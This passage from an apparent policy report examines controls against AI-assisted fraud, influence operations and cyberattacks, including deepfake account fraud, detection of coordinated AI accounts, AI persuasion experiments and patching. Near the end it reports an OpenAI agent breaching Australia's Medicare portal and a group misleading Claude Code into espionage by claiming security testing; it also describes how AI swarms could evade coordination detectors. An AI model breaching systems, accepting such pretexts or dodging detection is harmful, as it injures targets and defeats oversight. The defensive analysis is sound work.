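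Few victims now pay in a branch, which limits the scheme's reach. Branch payments accounted for 6% of APP losses in 2025, and mobile app payments for 52%. Calling the police also takes a lot of staff time, so the scheme couldn't easily handle a hundred times as many scams.

A cooling-off period delays a change to the account instead of a payment. In Singapore, a customer who sets up a phone to approve transactions must wait at least 12 hours before using it for high-risk ones. If a criminal tricks a customer out of their login details and registers a new phone, the customer has half a day to see the alert and call the bank.

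Customers can also set their own limits. ABN AMRO's *One in four Dutch people think they have nothing worth taking* advises people to set a daily limit on transfers. In November 2023, Singapore's three largest local banks began letting customers lock part of their savings so that nobody can move the money online. To unlock it, the customer may have to visit a branch or a cash machine, depending on the bank.

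Suppose a customer has £60,000, locks £50,000 of it and sets a daily limit of £2,000. A criminal who takes over the account can steal up to £2,000 on the first day and £10,000 in total. But the lock and limit offer little protection if the criminal can remove or raise them from the same app, so those changes should require a separate check or take effect only after a delay. A victim who trusts the scammer may still go to a branch and unlock everything, although the trip gives staff or relatives a chance to ask why.

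Reducing the average loss per case doesn't always reduce total losses. UK banks now often ask online shoppers for a one-time code, and criminals respond by tricking people into revealing it. UK Finance credits such checks with lowering the average loss per case, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025 for remote fraud using stolen card details. But the number of these cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses fell only from £432.3 million to £423.5 million. AI makes it cheaper to attack more people for less money each, so limits on individual accounts need to be combined with controls that cover many accounts at once.

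### Voices and faces

Some banks identify telephone customers by voice recognition, but to keep out cloned voices they must also detect whether a voice is AI-generated. UK Finance calls voice recognition an effective tool. Losses from unauthorised telephone banking fraud fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record, although UK Finance notes that fewer people now bank by telephone. Losses from internet banking fraud, which doesn't involve voice checks, also fell by 32% that year, so voice recognition can't explain the whole improvement. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that cloned voices have already made telephone banking unsafe.

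Advising customers to judge voices themselves helps them less. *Online financial frauds and scams in an AI world* (2026), a leaflet from the European Banking Authority (EBA), gives much the same advice as the FBI, with a similar warning that AI speech can sound very natural. Fideuram's chairman believed he was speaking to someone he knew.

Banks use face checks mainly when someone opens an account online. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. In May 2024, the Dutch finance minister told parliament that a reported attack on face recognition, in which criminals copied people's faces to empty their accounts, hadn't happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën*, 2024).

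Two years later, prosecutors told an Amsterdam court that a man had used deepfakes to open accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). They said he had submitted doctored images of his own face with stolen identity documents. Some of the documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent copies of their identity papers. The man denied knowing about the deepfakes and said someone else had made them by taking over his computer.

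Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), a Dutch news summary of the verdict on 17 June, reports that a man opened 47 accounts at ABN Amro using deepfake photos of victims. Criminals used the accounts for, among other things, scams in which they posed as a bank's help desk. The court sentenced the man to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended.

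ABN AMRO discovered the fraud because one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. That mismatch would have been just as suspicious if the selfie had been an ordinary photograph. The bank then investigated and found the other accounts. Since the man had started from pictures of his own face, a search for similar faces under different names might have connected the accounts sooner, unless the editing had changed his face too much. Such a search works without knowing whether AI was used, but the bank would have to compare every new customer's face with those of its existing customers, which many people would find intrusive.

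Accounts like these also weaken payee-name checks. If a criminal opens an account in the name of a real person called Anna de Vries and tells the victim to pay Anna de Vries, the name will match. Name checks therefore depend on the receiving bank knowing who its customers are.

A bank can still catch a false customer after the account opens. DNB's *Update FATF-warning lists November 2026* (2026) explains that Dutch banks must keep monitoring their customers and report unusual transactions. An account that receives £4,000 from a stranger and sends it abroad ten minutes later is suspicious no matter how its owner passed the face check. A low payment limit on new accounts also helps, but less against someone who has opened 46 of them.

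Some banks also monitor how customers behave while using an app. BioCatch, which sells software for this, says in a foreword to UK Finance's report that the software can spot an impostor who has the correct login details. This should work against both human thieves and programs. But as customers begin to let AI agents pay for things, software that expects a person's habits may flag the agent, just as a deepfake detector flags the director who lost her voice. The bank would then have to check whether the customer had authorised the agent.

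### The controls compared

| Control | What it checks | Needs AI attribution? | Evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming with whoever first asked | Whether they really made the request | No | Would probably have stopped the Fideuram theft | A criminal controls the stored number |
| Payee-name check | Whether the name fits the account | No | UK redirection losses fell 37% from 2020 to 2025, alongside other measures | The payee is correctly named but dishonest |
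| Hold on a payment | Whether anyone objects before the money leaves | No | UK and Singaporean banks use holds, but their separate effect is unclear | The victim still believes the scammer |
| Cooling-off period | Whether the customer objects to a change | No | Singapore requires 12 hours for a new phone, but the separate effect is unclear | The customer misses the alert |
| Daily limit or lock | How much money can leave | No | Limits the loss per account by design | Someone lifts the limit, or criminals attack more accounts |
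| Branch staff calling the police | Whether the customer seems to be a victim | No | Prevented £58.8 million of losses in the UK in 2025 | Most victims pay by phone or computer |
| Recall of a payment | Whether the money is still in the account | No | Recovered at least €53 million of Fideuram's €95 million | The money has already moved on |
| Voice recognition | Whether the caller sounds like the customer | Yes, to reject clones | UK telephone banking losses fell 53% in 2025, partly because fewer people use it | A clone passes as the customer |
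| Face check | Whether a selfie fits an identity document | Yes, to reject doctored images | Let one man open at least 46 accounts at ABN AMRO | A doctored image passes as a real selfie |
| Deepfake detection in calls | Whether the voice is synthetic | Yes | Accurate on familiar voice generators, much less so on compressed audio | The criminal speaks in person or sends a text |

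## What works against influence operations when the author is unknown?

Unlike fraud, an influence operation leaves no money to refund. For example, 500 fake accounts might argue that a city's planned bridge is a waste of money, a lawful opinion that many real residents share.

Polls are unlikely to show how many people the accounts persuaded. If about half the city supports the bridge, pollsters would need to survey about 157,000 people before the campaign and another 157,000 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-percentage-point fall in support. They still wouldn't know whether the accounts had caused the fall. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a much larger campaign on Twitter before the 2016 US election. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content and that researchers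 could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. The agency may still have achieved other aims, such as spreading distrust.

Without a harm they can measure, platforms rely mostly on rules about how people behave.

### Actors, behaviour and content

François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, divides online deception into three parts.

| Part | Question | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
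| Actors | Who is behind the campaign? | Russian military intelligence posing as "Guccifer 2.0" | Well-funded actors hide, and return after a ban |
| Behaviour | How do they make it look bigger than it is? | Bots, troll farms and paid engagement | Outsiders see much less than the platform does |
| Content | What do the posts say? | False cures for serious illnesses | Human rights law protects much of the speech |

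One campaign can involve all three. In September 2014, Twitter accounts spread reports of a chemical accident in Louisiana, with false images and a warning to take shelter. Officials soon established that the accident was a hoax, but platforms and the US government took years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency ran the accounts. A platform that waited for proof of who was responsible would have acted far too late.

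François thinks regulators concentrate on content because everyone can see it. Technology companies mostly focus on behaviour. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy forbids networks of false accounts, pages or groups under common control that deceive people about who is behind them. Meta reserves the term *coordinated inauthentic behaviour* for sophisticated cases in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection. It applies the policy "agnostic of content or ideology". The policy also passes the substitution test, because it covers 500 false accounts whether a troll farm or a program runs them.

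In March 2019, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines under this approach because the operators had coordinated through fake accounts. Some had posted hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in wheelchairs, but Facebook didn't have to judge those posts.

The policy is weaker when the accounts are real. *IO Factory* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which people post centrally shaped AI content from their own accounts. If 500 residents post messages that a campaign office wrote for them, nobody has lied about who they are, and many people would call it ordinary campaigning.

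### How to detect coordination

Detection methods look for accounts that resemble each other more than independent people should. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, tested this on 49 million tweets. They used 9,663 accounts that Twitter had linked to operations from six countries or groups of countries, and about 159,000 ordinary accounts that discussed the same subjects at the same time. The method works like this:

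1. For each account, list the links it shared, the tweets it reposted, the hashtag sequences it used and the users it reposted very quickly.
2. Give rare items more weight. Two accounts that share a famous singer's video have little in common, but two that share an article almost nobody else has seen may be working together.
3. Score the similarity of each pair of accounts. If each shared three equally rare links and two were the same, their similarity is 2/3.
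4. Compare the wording of their tweets separately.
5. Join accounts that are similar in any of these ways into one network.
6. Flag the accounts at its centre, which resemble many others that also resemble each other.

Earlier methods flagged pairs whose similarity passed a high threshold. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, little better than guessing. The combined network reached 0.84, and a classifier trained on the shape of the network reached 0.95. In some harder tests, more than 95% of the accounts the classifier flagged belonged to an operation.

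These figures probably overstate how well the classifier would work in everyday use. Twitter chose the known accounts, so the classifier learned to find the kind of campaign Twitter could already catch. The researchers also collected at most 100 tweets from each ordinary user, while the accounts in the Chinese operation averaged more than 2,600, which may have made the two groups easier to separate. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors on ordinary users who post as often as bots do, and on events that happened after those in the training data.

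Real supporters also coordinate. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and shared identity can produce similar patterns without any plan. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) describes telling an orchestrated operation from an online crowd as a persistent challenge. Before removing accounts, a platform needs other evidence, such as logins from the same device or one payment card used for many pages. Outside researchers usually can't see this evidence.

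### Can AI-run accounts avoid detection?

In a paper later published in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues warn about malicious AI swarms. These are groups of AI agents that keep persistent identities, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to reactions, need little supervision and can operate on several platforms. Older botnets repeated the same text on a schedule. A swarm could write each post afresh and have each account post at different hours, which would remove two of the similarities that detectors look for.

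AI agents may not hide their coordination unless told to. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network with 40 ordinary users and ten agents promoting a political candidate. When the researchers told the ten agents only who their teammates were, the agents coordinated almost as strongly as when they could discuss and vote on a strategy. Their posts became more alike and they reposted the same material, and a detector can use both signals. But these agents had no instructions to avoid detection.

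*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested campaigns designed to be harder to find. The researchers took real messages about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran from up to 195 public Telegram channels and added five to 20 invented channels. A language model wrote the invented channels' posts, which mixed ordinary news with a fictional claim, such as a rumour about a new humanitarian corridor. The researchers knew exactly which channels belonged to the campaign, which is rarely possible with real operations.

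| What the detector compares | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy and paste (perfect) | Each channel rewords the claim (AUROC 0.36–0.53) |
| Posting times | All post within five minutes (0.95–0.97) | Posts spread over six hours (0.42–0.54) |
| Shared links | Posts carry the same link (perfect) | Posts have no link |
| Similar words | Claims contain distinctive names (0.86–0.93) | Only five channels take part (0.63) |
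| Similar meaning | Each channel makes the claim four times a day (1.00) | Each channel makes a vague claim once a day |

An operator with a language model can reword posts, stagger them and drop links with almost no effort. But the detector that compares meanings caught every campaign that posted its claim four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

The quiet campaigns in the last row are harder to detect. The detector's AUROC was still 0.87 to 0.94, but an analyst who checked the ten channels it ranked most suspicious would have found at most one from the campaign. For the hardest version, a threshold low enough to catch eight of ten campaign channels also flagged 16.6% of the 195 real channels. That is about 32 false alarms, or four for every campaign channel caught.

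Those errors were also uneven across groups. The detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A detector based on similar words, tested during the war between Iran and Israel, flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels but only 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The data included only eight Israeli channels, so the exact rates mean little. Still, a platform that removed everything its detector flagged could unintentionally silence one side of a war.

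The problem may grow as honest people use AI more. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulation where a language model also wrote the ordinary channels. Those channels resembled each other about 40 times more than real ones do, and every detector failed. Real users who write with chatbots will probably vary more than the simulated channels did, since they have their own opinions and use different models.

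The experiment used only public messages. Telegram itself might have done better, because rewording a post doesn't hide a shared device or payment card. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) proposes another clue, a sudden change in how an account behaves, which could expose an old account that a campaign has bought. If a detector forces each of a campaign's accounts to post once a day instead of four times, the campaign loses three-quarters of its messages unless the operator can afford more accounts.

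### Slowing the spread

A platform can also limit how far any message travels. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* adds distribution to François's three parts for this reason.

WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, but its app can count how many times each has been forwarded. In 2019, WhatsApp limited users worldwide to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. In April 2020, it reduced the limit to one chat for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards.

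Suppose each chat has 20 readers and 2% of them forward a rumour, an average of 0.4 people per chat. If each forwarder sends it to five chats, that leads to two more forwarders on average, and after ten rounds more than 1,000 people are forwarding it. If each forwarder sends it to one chat, that leads to only 0.4 more on average, and the rumour soon dies out.

WhatsApp reported that the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70% after the 2020 change. This figure doesn't show how many of those messages were false or whether anyone's beliefs changed. Users can get around the limit by repeating the forward or copying the text into a new message. A program can do this thousands of times, so the limit fails the scale test against the operator's own accounts. It works better on the audience, because most rumours spread only when real people pass them on.

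### Showing who is speaking

Since 2018, Meta has required people who buy political advertisements in the United States to confirm their identity and location and to state who paid. Its *Inauthentic Behavior* rule also forbids advertisers to use false accounts to mislead people about an advertisement's origin, popularity or purpose. Neither rule depends on whether AI made the advertisement, but Meta has to recognise which advertisements are political. Victor Le Pochat and colleagues found in 2022 that, among advertisements that buyers hadn't declared political, Facebook missed 61% more political ones than it caught. In the United States, 55% of those it flagged weren't political. A foreign government can also pay a local resident to pass the identity check, which doesn't cover unpaid posts.

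In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where each account is based. Users quickly found popular accounts that posed as American patriots but were listed as based on other continents. Readers can use this information without knowing whether a person or a program writes the posts. But a virtual private network can disguise an account's location, an honest account may belong to an emigrant, and the location doesn't expose a domestic campaign. There is little evidence yet on whether readers trust an account less when its location contradicts who it claims to be.

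Signed records can also show who published a statement, and Rescorla suggests that governments start attaching them to what they publish. This would help a reader check whether a statement came from the election office, but it would not help with 500 anonymous opinions about a bridge.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Community Notes, also on X, lets volunteers add context to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, the software predicts each rating as

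rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates these values from past ratings. If 100 people on one side like a note and 100 on the other dislike it, their viewpoints explain the difference and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If both sides like it, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so the score rises. X normally shows a note once its helpfulness score reaches 0.40.

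X's Community Notes system treats posts and notes the same regardless of who or what wrote them. X has allowed AI programs to propose notes since 2025, and these need the same approval from human raters as notes written by people.

Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note reduces reposts by nearly half after it appears, but by only about a tenth over a post's whole life, because most of the spread happens before the note arrives. Notes also work only when there is a factual error to correct, so they can help against a fake photograph of a bridge collapsing but not against the opinion that the bridge costs too much.

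A platform could rank ordinary posts on the same principle. Suppose one post gets 1,000 likes from one political camp and ten from the other, while a second gets 300 and 250. A feed that adds up likes puts the first post on top. A feed that ranks posts by the smaller number puts the second on top, by 250 to ten, and another thousand likes from false accounts in the first camp wouldn't change that order.

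Swarms could attack this defence too. Schroeder and colleagues expect them to enter communities on both sides and make the two sides appear to agree. An operator would first need believable accounts in each camp with a history of disagreeing. Building these takes more work than buying likes, but AI agents could make such slow, patient work easy. The defence therefore still depends on measures that make accounts hard to multiply, such as personhood credentials.

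### Do AI labels reduce persuasion?

The main alternative is to label AI-generated content, which requires knowing that AI made it, and platforms often fail to apply the labels. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined posts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects that experts identified. When the researchers uploaded AI-generated material with its standard provenance signals intact, the platforms labelled 61% of it.

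Labeling more AI-written messages would matter more if labels changed what people believed. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to persuasion, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share the message. The policies, such as climate engineering, were unfamiliar, and few people had strong opinions on them.

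*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a different disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

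People learned little from the AI label, since 98% to 99% of every group realised they were talking to a chatbot. The label might do more in a news feed, where readers often can't tell whether AI is involved. Telling people the chatbot's aim halved the chatbot's effect. That message also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its aim, which may account for part of the difference.

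Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compare this with an EU regulation that requires political advertisements to name their sponsors. A duty to disclose a persuasive aim could cover paid human campaigners as well as chatbots, but a covert operation would ignore it.

Studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that labels can help people recognise AI content and counter misinformation, but can also reduce belief in true claims and increase belief in misleading posts that lack a label.

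### The experiment on Reddit

In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, location and politics from their past posts.

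The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum in April. In an early draft, the researchers reported that the comments were several times more persuasive than human ones, but they decided not to publish after the outcry. The result never went through review, so it is weak evidence of AI's power to persuade. The case is more useful as a test of the forum's rules.

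- *The ban on undisclosed AI and bots* clearly applied, but the moderators couldn't enforce it without recognising the AI. The researchers said that they had checked each comment before it went out, which made the accounts hybrid actors.
- *A cap on comments* would have done nothing. The accounts wrote about 14 a day in total, no more than a few enthusiastic members might.
- *A ban on invented identities* would have covered the false survivor whoever wrote the comment. Moderators can't demand proof of a trauma from everyone who mentions one, but they could compare an account's claims over time and look for contradictions.
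- *Rules against using several accounts to manipulate discussion* were the best chance. Volunteer moderators can't see login data, but Reddit can, and the company later said it had been able to detect many of the accounts.

None of these would reliably have caught a single careful account. A forum could require new members to build a record before they comment on sensitive subjects, but this would also delay honest newcomers who have painful experiences to share.

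### How far the discovered campaigns reached

The campaigns that AI companies have found so far seem to have had small audiences. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns, in May 2024, graded five operations on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and none scored above two. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed later investigations by AI providers and found little evidence that people had shared the content widely. They also cite an estimate that only about 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated.

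Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) includes an early-stage Iranian operation and a domestic Pakistani one that used AI widely. Both appear in the chapter on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, so Meta didn't need a separate category for the AI-assisted one.

These reports leave out campaigns that nobody has discovered. An AI company can examine accounts on its own service, but it can't see what a propagandist does with an open model at home. A swarm that behaved as Schroeder and colleagues fear would also be among the hardest campaigns to find, so we can't rule one out just because the known campaigns had small audiences.

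There is still good reason to expect many AI campaigns to fail. Bengio and colleagues point out that distributing a message often costs more than writing it. Participants in the chatbot experiments had agreed to a conversation, but people scrolling through a feed can ignore a stranger. AI has made writing almost free, but an operator still needs accounts that last, followers who listen and other people to pass the message on.

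## What protects computer systems whoever is attacking?

One unfixed flaw in one program may be enough to let an intruder into a hospital's network, and the hospital usually can't tell whether a person or an AI agent exploited it.

### Why network defence watches behaviour

Security teams had to protect systems without knowing who or what was attacking long before language models existed. In 1988, the Morris worm copied itself across the early internet with nobody directing it. Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* had already proposed that software should learn how each account normally behaves and flag unusual activity. If a payroll clerk's account usually opens 40 files a day and suddenly opens 4,000, someone should investigate, whether the clerk, a thief or a program is using it.

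Many security products instead look for known signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses a gang has used or the fingerprint of its malware. This also works without knowing who is attacking, but the signs go out of date when the attacker moves to a new address or rewrites the malware, which AI makes easy. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the investigations Google's security firm Mandiant carried out in 2025, Kutscher (2026) argues that such signs are no longer enough and recommends also looking for unusual behaviour, such as bulk downloads or unauthorised access to network equipment.

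Behaviour-based detection can miss a patient thief who opens only 45 files a day, and it may flag an honest clerk who starts using an AI agent and opens thousands. Hospitals therefore also need limits that hold when no alarm goes off.

### Entry, spread and theft

An attacker who wants a hospital's patient records first has to get into its computers. Verizon (2026), the US telecoms company, found that 31% of breaches in its annual study began with a software flaw. Flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common starting point for the first time in 19 years. Passkeys help protect against stolen passwords. Installing the vendor's repair, or patch, for a known flaw closes that way in to every attacker.

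An attacker who gets into a receptionist's computer still has to reach the records. Network segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only approved connections between them. If a network of 1,000 computers is divided into 20 segments of 50, the attacker can directly reach 49 other machines instead of 999. The receptionist's computer can get today's list from the appointments system, but it can't connect to the records database. The appointments system can connect to that database, so a flaw there could still give the attacker a route to the records.

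Segmentation is especially useful against fast attackers because it is in place before they arrive. Some gangs specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second gang. Kutscher reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team can't investigate an alert in 22 seconds, but segmentation blocks connections without waiting for the team to respond. He also recommends isolating backups and the systems that manage other machines, because ransomware gangs now try to destroy a victim's means of recovery.

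Finally, the attacker has to get the data out. The hospital can limit where its records server sends data and how much it sends each day. If a patient's record takes up one megabyte and the server can send one gigabyte a day to outside addresses, an intruder can take about 1,000 records a day. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, and 122 days in cases of espionage or North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. At 1,000 records a day, those intruders would take about 14,000 and 122,000 records. Using a hundred AI agents wouldn't increase the total, because the limit applies to the server.

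### Removing whole classes of flaw

Writing software in a "memory-safe" programming language such as Rust can prevent thousands of flaws that would otherwise have to be patched one at a time. Suppose a program reserves space for a 16-character name and receives 20 characters. In C or C++, the extra characters may overwrite neighbouring data, and attackers can sometimes use this kind of mistake to take control of the computer. Rust rejects many such mistakes before the program runs and stops the program if it tries to write outside the reserved space.

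*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android phone software in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Google's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 of these flaws per million lines. Google had found one in roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, and fixed it before release.

One flaw is too few for a precise rate. A true rate of about 1.1 per million lines could plausibly have produced the same result, but even that would be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A bigger uncertainty is that people have had much longer to search the old code, so more flaws may turn up in the Rust code.

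The one flaw was in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4% of the code where programmers are responsible for some of the checks. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of data with guard areas, so an attack would have caused a crash instead of succeeding. Rust also seems to save work. Google's programmers spent about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++, and had to withdraw medium and large changes about a quarter as often.

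Memory safety doesn't help if a program gives the wrong person permission to read a file, or if a con artist persuades the help desk to reset a password.

The larger problem is the C and C++ code already in use. Since Rescorla expects attackers to outpace patching, he suggests using AI to rewrite vulnerable programs in safer languages, which used to take too much engineering time. His main example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. After Anthropic bought it, its developers used the company's Fable model to move it from the Zig language to Rust in less than two weeks.

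Rescorla also has doubts about this approach. There are fewer examples of rewrites from C or C++, and engineers can't easily review so much new AI-written code, so they have to trust it. A rewrite could remove memory flaws but introduce mistakes in the program's logic. Mathematical proofs and AI code review might catch these mistakes, but he considers the security of large rewrites an open question. Partial rewrites carry less risk. Google, for example, has replaced the parts of its Chromium browser that read PNG images and web fonts from strangers' websites.

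### What Mythos found in Firefox

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows how much repair old code can need. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces Mozilla's announcement that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the bugs the project found as high severity, meaning that ordinary activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate and 11 were low. One of the bugs was 20 years old. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

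Most of these flaws wouldn't have been enough to take over a computer. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few permissions, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out.

Mozilla also learned from the attacks that failed. Security researchers had previously found several ways to escape the sandbox by altering "prototypes", templates that many parts of a program share. Mozilla responded by making the templates unchangeable by default instead of repairing each route separately. The logs show that the AI tried this approach many times and that the new design blocked it.

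This matters for the scale test because a barrier that stops 99% of attempts will eventually fail if an attacker keeps trying, whereas a template that can't be changed will stay the same even after thousands of attempts.

### When attackers are faster than repairs

A patch protects people only once they install it. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains why patches take time to reach them. The vendor has to confirm the reported bug, write a fix and test it. Another company, such as a mobile network, may then have to approve the update before customers can install it, and some systems have to restart. AI can help with the programming, but a hospital still has to find a safe time to restart its equipment.

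Attackers have become much faster. Google estimates that the average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and minus seven days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that attacks began before a patch was available. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers research by the security company Rapid7 on the third quarter of 2026.

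Organisations have become slower at patching flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as exploited by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. These data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws. Verizon attributes the slowdown to the number of flaws, and Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that the typical organisation in Verizon's study faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before. A study by the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days to patch known exploited flaws, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026).

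The time that an organisation spends exposed is roughly

days exposed = days until it patches − days until the first attack

or zero if the patch comes first.

| First attack | Days exposed if patching takes 43 days | Days exposed if patching takes 87 days |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days after the patch | 0 | 24 |
| 7 days after the patch | 36 | 80 |
| Same day as the patch | 43 | 87 |
| 7 days before the patch | 50 | 94 |

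An organisation that took 43 days to install patches was ahead of the average attacker in 2018 but would now be exposed for about 50 days. Even if it installed each patch on release, it would still have been exposed for a week beforehand.

Each day a system is exposed becomes riskier as the number of attackers grows. Suppose an exposed hospital has a 1% chance of an attack each day. Over 50 days, the chance of at least one attack is about 40%, and patching within a week of release reduces it to about 13%. If cheap AI agents raise the daily risk to 10%, the chance is 77% even with patching within a week. Fast patching still helps, but the hospital also needs segmentation and limits on outgoing data to reduce the damage from attacks that get in.

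These averages cover only flaws that attackers used, and another count gives a very different result. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws in CISA's list and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation. Only 12.9% were in use by the day of publication, while 46.9% took more than a year. Part of the difference arises because CISA started the list in November 2021 by adding many flaws that attackers had already used for some time. But attackers clearly keep using old flaws, so a hospital that patches only flaws discovered this week will miss many that attackers use.

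### Shorter deadlines for disclosure

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately and publish the details after a deadline. In November 2026, two prominent groups shortened their deadlines.

*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets out the new rules at Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws. The team used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the patch. It has dropped the extra 30 days because AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The 90-day deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

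Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic says different people increasingly find the same flaw. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding a secret flaw each day, the chance that they find it within 90 days is 9%. If the daily chance is 1%, the risk is 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30.

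This reduction is worthwhile only if the vendor can finish the repair in 30 days. Otherwise, publication reveals an open flaw to every attacker. Vendors also warned Project Zero that strict deadlines could make them fix its reports ahead of more serious ones, or give up on deadlines they couldn't meet, so Project Zero is phasing in the change. Anthropic will agree to longer timetables for software that is hard to update, such as systems in critical infrastructure. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), written for the software company Red Hat, argues that AI's speed shouldn't override a process that depends on people and trust.

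### Three incidents involving AI

In three recent incidents, an AI system did much of the attacker's work. The defenders could have responded to all three without knowing that AI was involved.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that used the company's Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. It estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The group had told the model it was doing legitimate security testing.

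Anthropic ran the model, so it could see that AI was involved, and it closed the accounts. The targets would have seen more familiar signs, namely widely available hacking tools, stolen passwords used in unusual places and someone collecting large amounts of data. Segmentation and limits on outgoing data apply to all of these. The speed was less familiar. There were thousands of requests, often several per second, so a defence that relied on staff reading each alert would have struggled.

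In the second incident, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A portal can check each request to confirm that the sender is allowed to see the data, and it can cap how many records one session retrieves. Both controls would work the same way whether the attacker was an AI agent or a person. The three-month delay suggests that the portal's monitoring either missed the breach or raised an alert that nobody followed up. OpenAI could also have limited which outside systems its agent could reach.

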